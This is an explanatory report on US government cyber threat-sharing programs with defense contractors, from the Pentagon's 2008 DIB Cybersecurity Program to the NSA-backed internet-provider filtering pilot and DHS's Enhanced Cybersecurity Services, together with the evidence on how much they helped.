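# Cyber threat sharing between the US government and defense contractors: the programs, their record, and their fit for AI developers

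## Defense contractors, their attackers and what threat sharing means

Cyber threat sharing is the exchange of information about computer intruders, such as the internet addresses they use, the files they leave behind and the ways they get in. Since 2008, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has exchanged such information with the companies that build its weapons. Other agencies later added classified warnings and free protective services. In 2025 several developers of the most capable AI models became defense contractors, and in 2026 the government also made sharing arrangements with AI developers.

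These programs share warnings because an intruder who attacks one company after another tends to reuse tools, so a warning from the first victim can protect the others. Counting the warnings is much easier than finding out whether they stopped any attacks.

### The defense industrial base

The defense industrial base is the companies and other organizations, at every level of the supply chain, that develop, make or maintain what the US military uses. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024) includes foreign firms in it, along with suppliers of software and other critical services. A prime contractor has a direct contract with the department, while a subcontractor supplies a prime contractor or another subcontractor.

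Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman together received about a third of the Pentagon's domestic contract spending in recent years, according to Luke Nicastro's Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2024). At least one of these five was a prime contractor on 58 of 78 major weapons systems. The rest of the defense industrial base includes shipbuilders, university laboratories and companies such as Microsoft and IBM, which earn most of their revenue from civilian customers.

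Official estimates of the size of the defense industrial base differ by a factor of more than three. CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector* page gives more than 100,000 companies and their subcontractors. The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) gives about 200,000, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. The Pentagon's 2024 strategy gives about 300,000. A September 2025 Pentagon rule on cybersecurity certification estimated that it would affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

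None of these figures is a complete count. The Pentagon has not kept a shared record of its suppliers, according to *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?* (Bresler, Bresler and Lipa, 2026). The paper uses federal contract records to count 48,035 vendors with direct Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2024, down from 67,797 in fiscal 2015. That count leaves out subcontractors and includes some large corporations several times, because those corporations register under more than one identifier.

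For threat sharing, the number of companies that hold sensitive military information matters more than the total number of contractors. Many contracts contain DFARS 252.204-7012, the reporting clause, which requires contractors to protect defense information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In the Federal Register notice *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2024), the Pentagon estimated that the clause covers at most 80,000 contractors. It cautioned that the clause can appear in contracts that involve no exchange of protected information. According to the same notice, there were 12,000 cleared contractors, companies licensed to handle classified information, in 2022.

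### Why spies go after unclassified networks

A machine shop needs the drawing to make a part, so drawings go to whoever makes the part. Many of them are controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The Pentagon's rule on contractor cybersecurity, in eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), lists engineering drawings, specifications, process sheets, manuals and source code among its examples of technical information.

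Contractors keep classified material on separate systems. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also grants companies their clearances, authorizes and oversees about 5,500 of these systems across industry, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). The unclassified drawings usually sit on the company's ordinary network, which is connected to the internet.

An intruder on that network can steal trade secrets and skip generations of research and development. According to the Department of Defense strategy, spies can also use what they learn from one contractor to choose targets for later operations, including weak points in critical infrastructure. Sabotage, such as destroying data or halting a production line, harms the military even if the attacker learns nothing. George Mason University (2026) also divides foreign adversaries' aims into stealing designs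 and data and harming production. It places the greatest risk among component makers, small software vendors and newcomers, which know their products well but seldom know how to fend off a foreign intelligence service.

Attacks on defense contractors are well documented. HSToday, citing a GAO review, reported that Chinese hackers breached five US defense and technology firms in November and December 2021 and took passwords that let them into the firms' systems to intercept sensitive communications. In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described state-sponsored hackers, criminals and activists from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia targeting the sector. Some of them approached employees directly or exploited the hiring process, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Industry* coverage. In 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to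 get classified information and technology from industry, though its remit covers insiders and deceptive business approaches as well as hacking.

### Who runs what

Besides DCSA, a handful of bodies recur in the history of these programs:

- DC3, the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, runs the DIB Cybersecurity Program, the voluntary sharing program begun in 2008, and is the single clearinghouse for contractors' unclassified reports.
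- DCISE, an office inside DC3, analyzes those reports and exchanges threat information with contractors.
- The Pentagon's Chief Information Officer oversees its cybersecurity programs for contractors and issued the 2024 rule on who may join the DIB Cybersecurity Program.
- The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has since 2020 had an unclassified office for working with companies, the NSA Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.
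- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and works with critical industries of every kind.
- The National Defense ISAC is the contractors' own information sharing and analysis center, a body through which companies in one industry share threat information.

### Indicators, techniques and incident reports

A threat indicator is a technical trace of an attacker that a defender can search for or block, such as a web domain, an internet address or a file's fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the file's contents, so every exact copy of the file has the same one.

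Suppose an employee of an aircraft-parts maker opens an attachment, and a hidden program starts sending data to a domain that imitates a supplier's invoice site. The company's security staff find the program and record the domain, which is now an indicator. A second company that receives the indicator can use it in two ways, both involving the lookup server that gives computers a site's numerical address before they connect to it. Its staff can block the domain on that server, so that if the same program gets onto their network, it can't reach its operator through that domain. They can also search the server's old logs. If a machine in the purchasing department looked up the domain three weeks ago, it is probably infected already, and the staff know which machine to disconnect.

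Indicators go out of date quickly. An attacker can register another domain for a few dollars, and changing a single byte of a file changes its fingerprint. A technique is a method of attack, such as logging in through a company's remote-access service with stolen passwords. Attackers change their techniques more slowly, but defenders can't simply add a technique to a blocklist. They have to write a rule that detects the behavior or close the opening it relies on. DCISE issues both kinds of material, according to DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* page: a weekly roundup of indicators that defensive software can load automatically, and longer reports on particular hacking groups or the technologies they target.

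An incident report is a company's account of an intrusion into its own systems. The eCFR's definition of a cyber incident covers events with a "potentially adverse effect", so a contractor may have to report before it knows whether anything was stolen. One report may yield dozens of indicators or none.

To receive the government's classified information about attackers electronically through the DIB Cybersecurity Program, a company must have a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved storage for Secret material, an account for handling encryption equipment, and access to the Pentagon's secure voice and data systems. A clearance doesn't guarantee that a company has the storage, because many cleared facilities hold no classified material on site.

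### Three directions of sharing, and protective services

The government can share threat information with companies. In *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a 2026 briefing, DCISE director Terry Kalka said the office put out 1,260 threat products and 131,000 indicators in fiscal 2025, drawn from government sources and contractors. Those numbers measure what the office sent, not what the recipients did with it.

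Companies can also send information to the government. Contractors under the reporting clause must report incidents that affect protected information or critical support to military operations. Any contractor may volunteer more, such as a failed attack or a suspicious domain. DCISE analysts can then add what the government knows to a company's report and send the result to other participants as a warning, leaving out the company's name unless it waives anonymity.

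Companies can share what they find themselves with one another at a meeting, by telephone or through an ISAC, within the ordinary limits of contract and law. But government information is restricted under the program's rule in the eCFR. A participant may use it only on US-based systems and share it only inside the company, with US citizens who need it, unless the government authorizes something wider. An outside security provider can receive it with written approval. A prime contractor therefore cannot forward a government warning to a small subcontractor without authorization, even when the attacker is more likely to try the subcontractor first. The restriction makes it less likely that attackers will learn through a leak which of their domains the government has found.

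Protective services differ from information sharing because someone else does the blocking. The NSA's domain-filtering service checks a contractor's lookups against commercial threat data and the NSA's own knowledge, and blocks malicious ones. DC3's DCISE³ service watches a company's network traffic, scores possible threats and blocks the worst if the company wants it to. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, an older program, gave classified indicators to accredited providers, who used them to protect their customers. In each case the customer may never see an indicator. GAO's list of Pentagon help for small companies puts "information sharing" and "cybersecurity services" under separate headings. The distinction matters for the evidence because a filter that blocks thousands of connections shows little about the value of emailing the same domains to a company's security staff.

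### Five conditions for preventing a breach

A shared indicator prevents a breach only if it reaches the company under attack, is new to that company, arrives in time, can be acted on, and is acted on. If each condition independently held for four indicators in five, only about one indicator in three would meet all five. An indicator that met them all would still not stop an attacker who had switched to another domain.

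Until April 2024, only cleared contractors could join the DIB Cybersecurity Program. That excluded an estimated 68,000 other companies that the reporting clause might cover. About 80,000 companies are now eligible, and about 1,300 take part. The ban on forwarding government information keeps most warnings from spreading beyond them.

Large contractors subscribe to commercial threat intelligence, and receiving a domain they already block adds no protection. Kalka said 95 percent of DCISE's threat data is not commercially available. If that is right, most of it should be new to most recipients, but the figure is the office's own and the briefing includes no method for calculating it. Even a new indicator may not be useful, because a domain that one attacker used once, against one company, may never appear again.

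Warnings that start with a victim are hard to deliver in time. The 72 hours in the reporting clause start when a company discovers an incident, and the intruder may have been inside for months by then. Analysis takes more time, and a weekly roundup can add several days. DCISE also sends quicker alerts, and its staff phone companies in an emergency. Searching logs for a late indicator, as described above, can still expose an intruder who is already inside and limit the damage, but it can't prevent the break-in.

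An indicator that arrives in time may still be unusable. Copying a classified indicator into an ordinary firewall would put classified information on an unclassified system, which GAO lists as a security violation called a data spill. By 2024 the Pentagon had added an interface that lets companies' software fetch threat data, but it also offered downloads that included PDF files, from which a person may have to copy the indicators by hand. Two years later DCISE still listed encrypted email first among its channels, and automated exchange in the standard formats was still under development. A domain name sent without context also gives the recipient little help in judging how urgent the threat is or whether blocking the domain will break something. One commenter on the 2024 rule proposed that the information sent to uncleared firms include an "impact statement" explaining why it matters. Officials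 replied in the Federal Register by pointing to their existing privacy and classification guides.

Members of the DIB Cybersecurity Program are not required to use the information they receive, and they act on it at their own risk and expense. A large prime contractor has analysts who can check an indicator against its logs the same afternoon. A forty-person machine shop may have one employee who manages its computers alongside other duties, and an email from DCISE waits until that person has time to open it.

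## 2007–2010: The Pentagon starts sharing with sixteen contractors

In June 2007 intruders got into a computer system in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed the attack but declined to say where it came from, according to DVIDS, a military news service. The Financial Times attributed it to the Chinese military.

In March 2008 the Pentagon reported that intruders, apparently based in China, had targeted contractors' networks as well as its own in 2007, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2010). The Wall Street Journal later reported that spies had taken design information on the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat jet, from companies helping to build it. Those breaches began as early as 2007.

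### The meetings with chief executives

Nextgov's *Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats* (2009), the main contemporary account of the Pentagon's response, draws on interviews with a dozen industry and government officials. They said the Pentagon formally launched its sharing effort in September 2007, then spent a year working out a legal arrangement for exchanging information confidentially. Gordon England, then deputy defense secretary, made sure the companies' top executives heard about the threat. Robert Lentz, a deputy assistant secretary, oversaw the program.

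Accounts differ on when the executives heard about it. John Grimes, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in a speech that the department had gathered 20 defense chief executives three months earlier and explained the weaknesses of their networks. Aviation Today's *editors note assuring information* (2007) reported the speech that December, so the meeting probably took place in the late summer or autumn of 2007. The Nextgov article describes a meeting in mid-2008, at which officials gave chief executives temporary security clearances and told them about successful attacks on the government and their own companies. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert who knew of the meeting, said the executives "went in with dark hair and came out with white hair." There may have been two meetings, or the article's sources may have misremembered the date of a single meeting. The 2007 meeting is better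 documented because Grimes spoke about it within months.

Sources give different starting dates for the program for a similar reason. Lentz and other officials counted from the launch in 2007. The DoD Cyber Crime Center counts from 2008, when the program had 16 companies, most of them larger cleared contractors. By the spring of 2009 it had 30, including some smaller firms. The Pentagon called it the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Security/Information Assurance program and later shortened the name to the DIB Cybersecurity Program.

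### The framework agreement

A company joined by signing a standard two-party "framework agreement" with the Pentagon. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets out the agreement's main terms from when the Pentagon made the program permanent. The pilot's terms may have differed in detail.

Under those terms the government and the company agreed to share cybersecurity information regularly, securely and "to the greatest extent possible" to protect unclassified defense information on the company's own systems. Each company named its contacts, typically three to ten employees, and gave the government their citizenship and clearance details. The government checked those details before it sent the company anything.

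In the pilot, the Pentagon gave the companies classified and unclassified threat information, along with advice on good practice. Every two weeks it briefed them on network weaknesses and specific threats. The material came from several military and intelligence organizations, including the task force that defended military networks and the NSA center that watched for threats to them.

The companies told DC3 about intrusions into their networks. Lentz said the Pentagon expected a report within 72 hours, a deadline that the reporting clause later made compulsory. Each side had promised to share as much as possible, but could judge for itself what was safe to disclose.

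In January 2010 the Pentagon turned these working arrangements into formal policy. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cyber Security/Information Assurance (CS/IA) Activities* (2010) committed the department to maintaining DCISE, put DC3 in charge of daily operations, and assigned the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to support DCISE. It also directed the Pentagon's purchasing officials to use contracts to better protect unclassified information, two years before the first rule on the program and well before the reporting clause.

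### Why competitors agreed

Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, the two companies that confirmed in 2009 that they had joined the pilot, competed for military contracts, so neither had an obvious reason to tell the other about a break-in. They didn't have to under the pilot, because each reported to the Pentagon and received warnings from it.

The Pentagon was also their customer. Lentz argued that although the companies owned their networks, the information on them belonged to the government. Lockheed Martin, the largest federal contractor, held at least $33.5 billion in government contracts in 2006, more than 80 percent of them with the Pentagon, according to *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (The World, 2014), an excerpt from a book by the journalist Shane Harris. A company with that much Pentagon business would have found it hard to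 refuse a request to help protect the Pentagon's data, even though the program was voluntary.

Joining also benefited companies, because a company sees little of the attacks on its competitors. Steve Hawkins, a Raytheon vice president, said in 2009 that his company reported attempted attacks quickly and that the government could pass the information to other members. Kalka's 2024 presentation, *DC3 and the Defense Industrial Base*, compared the program to crowdsourcing, because one company's firewall may block activity that another's misses.

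Companies could contribute without revealing much about their business, such as bid prices or wing designs, because indicators like domain names and file fingerprints describe the attacker's tools. The circumstances of an attack can reveal more, so DCISE separates them from the indicators when it handles a report.

### How DCISE handles a report

The Department of Defense's *DIB CS/IA Incident Collection Form*, from a 2013 government filing, shows the process in detail, though some steps may have changed since the pilot. The aircraft-parts maker whose employee opened an infected attachment again serves as the example.

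**Submission.** One of the company's cleared contacts signs in to a restricted website with a digital certificate and files an initial report within 72 hours of identifying the incident. The contact can leave gaps and fill them in a follow-on report. If the company's mail filter had stopped the attachment, the contact could have sent only the indicators.

Most of the form's fields are labeled either for DCISE's use only or to be shared. The DCISE-only fields cover the company's name and location, whether the intruder took data, which military program the data belonged to, and the network address of the infected computer. The shared fields cover the method of attack, how the company detected it, when it began, whether it succeeded, and the indicators.

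The form has two boxes for describing the incident. In the private one, the parts maker might write that a buyer at its Wichita plant, which makes wing parts for a particular fighter, opened the attachment. In the other, it would write only that the attacker sent a fake supplier invoice. So the company itself does the first part of the anonymizing.

The company can submit the hidden program to DC3, which has a forensic laboratory for analyzing malware. Analysts generally run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and study its code to learn what it does. They may find, for example, a second domain that the program would contact if the first stopped working. Every member can then block that domain, even if it never appeared in the victim's logs. A Pentagon official quoted in Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014) said that a contractor reporting malware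 would get back an analysis and machine-readable indicators.

**Removal of the company's identity.** DCISE protects what the program's rules call attribution information, which includes the company's name and any combination of details that would point to it, such as a program description together with a factory's location. Protecting only the name would not have been enough in a group of 16, because a warning about an attack on the maker of a certain radar would have identified the victim to anyone in the industry.

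DCISE describes the threat and the countermeasures in a customer response form. The company that reported the incident can ask to review the final version before anyone else sees it. If the company doesn't reply within two federal business days, DCISE sends the form out on the third. The review gives the company a chance to catch a revealing detail, but it delays the warning. Suppose the parts maker identifies the intrusion on a Tuesday and reports it on Friday, and DCISE finishes the form on Monday. If the company asks for a review and doesn't reply, the other members get the warning on Thursday, nine days after the discovery.

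**Distribution.** The finished document goes to other members and to government agencies. During the pilot, Lentz said, threat information came in two versions. Executives could give the unclassified report to their network technicians, who needed it to block a domain. A separate classified report supplied context that could help a company decide how seriously to take the threat, but only people with clearances could read it. The Pentagon was still building DIBNet, its network for communicating with members, when GAO reviewed the arrangements in 2010.

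An incident report could also lead to a damage assessment, in which the Pentagon worked out what an intrusion meant for weapons programs, research and future military operations. The Pentagon needed the attacker's domain to warn other companies, but to assess the damage it had to establish which drawings the intruder had copied.

The form also has a yes-or-no field for whether an indicator from DCISE had detected the activity. Counting the "yes" answers would measure the program's usefulness better than counting the indicators sent, although a "yes" could mean that the company found an intruder already inside its network.

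DCISE has since added longer reports to its briefings and responses to single incidents. Threat Activity Reports cover hacking groups, and Cyber Targeting Analysis Reports cover targeted technologies. A radar maker that learns of sustained interest in its technology can put more effort into protecting the part of its network that holds it, before it has an incident to report.

### Fear of leaks, lost contracts and lawsuits

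Before the pilot, executives had avoided telling the government about break-ins because they feared bad publicity and the loss of future business. Some members also worried that hackers would try harder if they knew the military and intelligence agencies were helping protect a company's network. Many companies would not confirm their membership in the program, and Lentz refused to name them. GAO heard similar concerns across several industries in 2010, including fear of public disclosure and of losing market share. In testimony to Congress that February, Bodenheimer (2010), a government contracts lawyer, asked for limits on companies' legal liability.

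Anonymity eased only some of these fears. It protected a victim from its competitors and made an embarrassing news story less likely. But DCISE is part of the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could see from its private fields which supplier had lost military data. A company worried about its next contract had to trust that an honest report would not count against it. Lentz told the Nextgov reporter, "This is all about trust." He told a House subcommittee in May 2009 that a strong legal and policy framework protected both sides, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2010).

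The written protections had limits, at least as they stood on the 2013 form. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon promised to claim any exemptions that applied and to tell a company if its information might be released, so that the company could object, but the objection could fail. The Pentagon could also use information that did not identify the victim to help organizations outside the program. It could refer records about members' contacts to law enforcement if they indicated a possible violation of law, including civil law. Congress did not add protection against lawsuits until 2015.

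Officials quoted in the 2014 Nextgov article said companies became more willing to share over time. But these officials were speaking for the Pentagon, and the article has no figures on how many incidents companies had previously withheld.

### Early assessments

Lentz, the official responsible for the pilot, told the House subcommittee that it was "very successful" at getting timely threat information to companies and timely incident reports back. He gave no figures in his spoken testimony and declined to tell the Nextgov reporter which threats or attacks had come to light. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association of intelligence professionals, urged the White House to support the program fully but called it a "fledgling effort".

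GAO described the pilot in July 2010 without evaluating it. GAO surveyed 56 company and industry representatives in defense, banking, communications, energy and information technology. Of these, 98 percent expected timely and usable threat information from the government to a great or moderate extent, but only 27 percent said they received it. For usable classified or sensitive information, the figures were 87 and 16 percent. The results combine all five industries, so they don't show whether pilot members fared better than others. GAO also cautioned that the results could not be generalized beyond the people surveyed.

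One industry official told GAO that access to classified information had no value because companies couldn't share it, and asked for unclassified information they could act on. This criticism applies to the pilot's classified reports, which reached only cleared employees, but the pilot also produced unclassified ones.

Information seemed to flow better from industry to government. The government council for the defense sector told GAO that industry was providing timely and usable threat information to a great or moderate extent. The council was less satisfied with the staff and resources that companies committed. These were officials' impressions of the whole sector, and GAO did not test them against incident records.

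Looking back in 2014, a Pentagon official said the department's indicators and countermeasures were "not always terribly useful" to contractors, because the same attackers might use slightly different tactics against them. The official added that contractors had proved very good at finding attackers and feeding indicators back into the program. If that is right, much of a member's benefit came from what other companies found, and so depended on how many took part. In 2010 the Pentagon planned to open the pilot to every qualified cleared contractor.

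## 2011–2014: Classified indicators delivered through internet providers

An industry official told GAO in 2010 that classified information had no value, because a cleared employee could read a classified warning but could not copy its indicators into the company's ordinary firewall.

The NSA kept many of its indicators classified to protect its sources and methods. If a hacking group learned that the agency knew about one of its domains, the group could stop using the domain and might work out how the agency had found it. A company needed cleared staff and secure facilities to use classified indicators legally, and most contractors lacked them.

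In 2011 the Pentagon tried giving classified indicators to a few large internet providers that could meet the security requirements. The providers used them to filter the traffic of contractors that volunteered, which protected the contractors without requiring them to hold the classified indicators themselves.

### The 2011 pilot

The Pentagon launched the pilot in June 2011, according to the security news site Dark Reading. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink filtered traffic for 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, CSC and SAIC, according to Nextgov's *NSA partners with ISPs to prevent cyberattacks on defense companies* (2011), which relied on a Washington Post report. In August, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn put the number of contractors at about 20.

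A contractor with the right clearances and equipment could run the filters itself instead of relying on its internet provider. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012) that the NSA gave its material either to the provider or directly to the contractor.

### How the filtering worked

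The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over dealing with the internet providers in January 2012 and had to explain the arrangement publicly, because the indicators could include personal details such as email addresses. The steps below come mainly from DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot (JCSP)* (2012) and its successor, the *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013).

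The government first chose the indicators, which were of five kinds: internet addresses, domains, email headers, files, and strings (sequences of characters found only in one attacker's tools). During the 2011 pilot, the Pentagon sent them straight to the providers. After the handover, they went through US-CERT, the DHS cyber emergency team, which tested them for false alarms on a trial version of the sensors that guarded federal networks.

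The provider received the indicators over a secure channel and turned them into signatures, which are pieces of code that let a machine recognize an indicator in passing traffic. It then applied the signatures in two ways.

One was email filtering. Suppose someone sends the aircraft-parts maker another fake supplier invoice. On its way to the company, the message passes through the provider's equipment, which compares its attachments, links and header with the signatures. If one matches, the provider can quarantine the message before the buyer in the purchasing department sees it.

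The other was DNS sinkholing, which uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Suppose the invoice got through last month, before anyone knew about it, and the hidden program is already running on the buyer's computer. When the program queries a lookup server for the address of its operator's domain, the provider recognizes the domain and returns the address of a harmless "sinkhole" server instead. The program connects to that server and receives no instructions. The provider also learns that a computer at the parts maker tried to reach the domain, but not what the program would have sent.

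The email filter could prevent a break-in, but the sinkhole could only expose one and limit the damage. An intruder could avoid the sinkhole by programming the malware to contact a numerical address, which needs no lookup.

When a signature produced a match, the provider notified the customer, as far as its contract and the security rules allowed. With the customer's permission, it could also report the match to the government. Under the 2013 terms, that report contained only the time, the indicator involved and the customer's industry. DHS could use these reports to see which indicators were producing matches, but not which company had been targeted.

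### Wiretap law and consent

US law prohibits intercepting electronic communications without a court order or the consent of one of the parties. Some Justice Department officials worried that the pilot would break privacy laws, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Officials answered that the providers did the filtering and that the NSA would not receive the malicious code the filters caught. Lynn said in August 2011 that the government was "not monitoring, intercepting, or storing" private companies' communications.

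The arrangement depended on users' consent to monitoring, and each participant had to satisfy itself that its own policies secured that consent. An outsider who emailed a contractor had not consented, but the law requires consent from only one party to a communication.

EPIC requested the pilot's records in July 2011 and sued DHS for them in March 2012. After reading the documents DHS released, the group said the Pentagon had advised companies on how best to circumvent the wiretap law. EPIC was an opponent, and the Pentagon could have described the same advice as help with complying, because the law allows interception with consent.

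### Fifty-two detections, two from NSA data

Carnegie Mellon University assessed the pilot for the Pentagon. The Pentagon did not publish the study, but the Washington Post reported its findings in January 2012. Two trade publications that summarized the Post's report, Nextgov (*DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program*, 2012) and ExecutiveGov, both say that the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity and that only two of those detections came from NSA data the companies did not already have.

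Both summaries rely on the same newspaper article, so they do not confirm each other. Levin's description of the assessment at the March 2012 hearing is better support. He gave no numbers, but said Carnegie Mellon had concluded that the NSA provided few signatures the companies did not already know. He added that in many cases the companies had detected advanced attackers without signatures, using methods the NSA probably did not know about. General Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, did not dispute any of this in his reply.

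Two in 52 is about 4 percent, but with so few cases, the share could easily have been 1 percent or 10 percent in another three months. The summaries do not explain how the evaluators defined a case or established what each company already knew. They also do not describe the two attacks, so it is unclear whether the NSA's data stopped a routine nuisance or the theft of a weapon design. The count omits attacks that neither the NSA nor the companies noticed.

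The choice of participants probably lowered the figure. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman had large security staffs and had exchanged information with the Pentagon for years. Some of the data they "already had" may have come from the government through the DIB Cybersecurity Program, in which case the study would have counted earlier sharing against the pilot. Carnegie Mellon found that the service could help companies with weaker defenses, according to ExecutiveGov, but most of the pilot's participants had strong defenses.

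The study's other main finding was that the providers had shown they could handle the NSA's classified data, so the delivery method worked even though most of the data was not new.

### The Pentagon's and the NSA's case for the pilot

Lynn had been much more positive five months before the findings came out. About halfway through what was then a 90-day trial, he said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions and revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen", as Miles reported in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. He called the intelligence the "special sauce" in the companies' defenses and said the pilot appeared to be cost-effective.

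Lynn's hundreds of intrusions and Carnegie Mellon's 52 cases may differ so much because they count different things. If an attacker sends the same infected attachment to 200 employees, a filter blocks 200 emails, while an evaluator might record one case. Unlike Lynn's figure, the Carnegie Mellon figure separates what the NSA's data caught from what the companies would have caught anyway, so it is the better guide to what the classified indicators added.

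At the March hearing, Alexander replied that the assessment had come early in the pilot and that the sharing had improved since, though he offered no later figures to show this. He argued that industry and government each see attacks the other misses, so each needs the other's signatures. The pilot had also led the two sides to talk more. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better* likewise reported that he acknowledged initial shortcomings and said officials had applied the lessons.

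Alexander did give the committee an example. The NSA had seen an adversary, on networks abroad, trying to take about three gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. To stop the theft, officials had to find someone at the company and warn them in person, which Alexander compared to sending a letter by regular mail while the attack moved at network speed. The example supports his claim that the NSA can see things a contractor can't. It also supports automatic filtering, since a provider with the right signature could have acted at once. Alexander did not tell the committee whether the warning arrived in time.

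But he also said that a former head of the NSA's defensive branch had told him basic network upkeep would stop 80 percent of attacks. If that was even roughly right, many companies had more to gain from installing updates than from receiving classified indicators.

### The move to Homeland Security

In January 2012 the government restarted the effort as the 180-day Joint Cybersecurity Services Pilot. DHS took over relations with the internet providers, and the Pentagon continued to deal with the contractors. The two countermeasures stayed the same.

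The Pentagon had always meant the pilot to be a model for other industries. Lynn had mentioned power and transportation, which fall outside the Pentagon's responsibility. Senator John McCain doubted that DHS had the technical ability to lead on cybersecurity, and asked Alexander why Cyber Command should not lead instead. Alexander answered that DHS should lead on protecting civilian agencies and critical infrastructure inside the country, while the military defended the nation against attacks from abroad.

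In May 2012 the government made the service permanent. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Joint Cybersecurity Services Program (JCSP)* (2012) calls the second pilot a success because it had "met its goal to effectively share cyber-related information" with the providers. That goal was about delivering information, which Carnegie Mellon had already found to work. The document has no figures on attacks detected or prevented.

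At first, the permanent service was an optional extra available only to members of the DIB Cybersecurity Program. That program admitted only cleared contractors, so the uncleared machine shops that might have gained most from outside filtering could not buy it.

By January 2013 DHS was calling the service Enhanced Cybersecurity Services and planning to offer it to every critical infrastructure sector. On February 12 President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed the department to do so. The order covered 16 sectors, including energy, banking, hospitals and water systems as well as the defense industrial base.

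### Accreditation, providers and price

A company that wanted to become a provider signed a memorandum of agreement with DHS and then went through accreditation. Officials checked the clearances of its staff and buildings, examined the design of its systems, and decided whether to accept the remaining risk. The standard was high because some indicators were Top Secret and carried additional restrictions on who could see them.

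A company could instead become an "operational implementer" and receive the indicators to protect only its own network. It had to meet the same security requirements as a provider, so this route suited only organizations with substantial classified facilities. Contractors could also become providers and sell the service. Lockheed Martin, a participant in the original pilot, announced in February 2013 that it had signed an agreement to do so (Lockheed Martin, 2013).

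Customers needed no secure rooms or cleared employees, as CISA's *Detection and Prevention* later explained to potential buyers. They also did not have to buy the service from their own internet provider. But they never received the classified indicators, so they could not search their own logs for them.

The government supplied the indicators but did not pay for the filtering. Providers could charge for the service, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity Activities* (2012). Each set its prices in private contracts to which DHS was not a party, and there was no public price list. Lumen's product page, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, offers "custom pricing" on contracts of one, two or three years (Lumen was formerly called CenturyLink). A contractor therefore had to request a quote before it could judge whether the service was worth the price,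 and it could not inspect the secret data it would be paying for.

### The inspector general's findings in 2014

The DHS Office of Inspector General examined the program between November 2013 and March 2014. Its report, *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014), found that few organizations had joined. The program had 40 participants by May 2014. As of March, participants came from only three of the 16 sectors: defense, energy and communications.

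Only two providers were operating, and none had joined since DHS took over the program, which the inspector general dated to February 2013. Another 22 organizations had signed agreements to become providers or to protect their own networks, but most lacked the necessary security. Accreditation could take eight months, and DHS had completed it for only one provider.

The shortages of customers and providers reinforced each other. A company had little reason to spend months getting accredited as a provider for a market of 40 customers. DHS left most of the selling to the providers, and there were so few of them that hardly anyone was selling the service. Both operating providers told the auditors that the department should do more to publicize it.

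The auditors also found problems with the indicators. US-CERT sent the providers 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 a year. One provider said some were redundant, the formatting was inconsistent, and most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. This was one company's opinion, but only two were in a position to judge, and it matched what Carnegie Mellon had found about the NSA's data more than two years earlier.

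US-CERT could not easily have proved the provider wrong. Its analysts reviewed classified indicators by hand, and the auditors found that they had no way to validate an indicator's accuracy or check whether it was unique to the program. This finding seems to conflict with the department's 2012 statement that it tested indicators before release. The two may refer to different checks, because a test can show that a signature does not block innocent traffic without showing that the domain behind it belongs to an attacker. The inspector general concluded that without a better tracking system, the department could not accurately measure how effective each indicator or the program was.

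DHS accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. It brought in more security experts to speed up accreditation and promised a new outreach plan by October 2014. It also said it had held more than 100 briefings on a wider cybersecurity program that included the service. In May 2014, it had installed an analysis system on its Top Secret network that let analysts search the indicators and link them to sightings.

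The department defended some of the manual work, arguing that human reviewers protected privacy by making sure that what went to the providers would catch malware without disrupting lawful communications. The inspector general closed the recommendation about the analysis system after seeing documents that approved the system for use, but the auditors had not tested whether the indicators had improved.

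### Later expansion and an unclear end

DHS opened the program to organizations of all sizes in June 2015, according to Nextgov's *DHS-Supported Scans of Private Networks Prompt Suspicions of Domestic Surveillance* (2016). Any public or private organization based in the United States could now sign up, even if it was outside the critical infrastructure sectors. The department also added a third service, netflow analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in records of which computers connected to which. It alerts the customer but doesn't block traffic.

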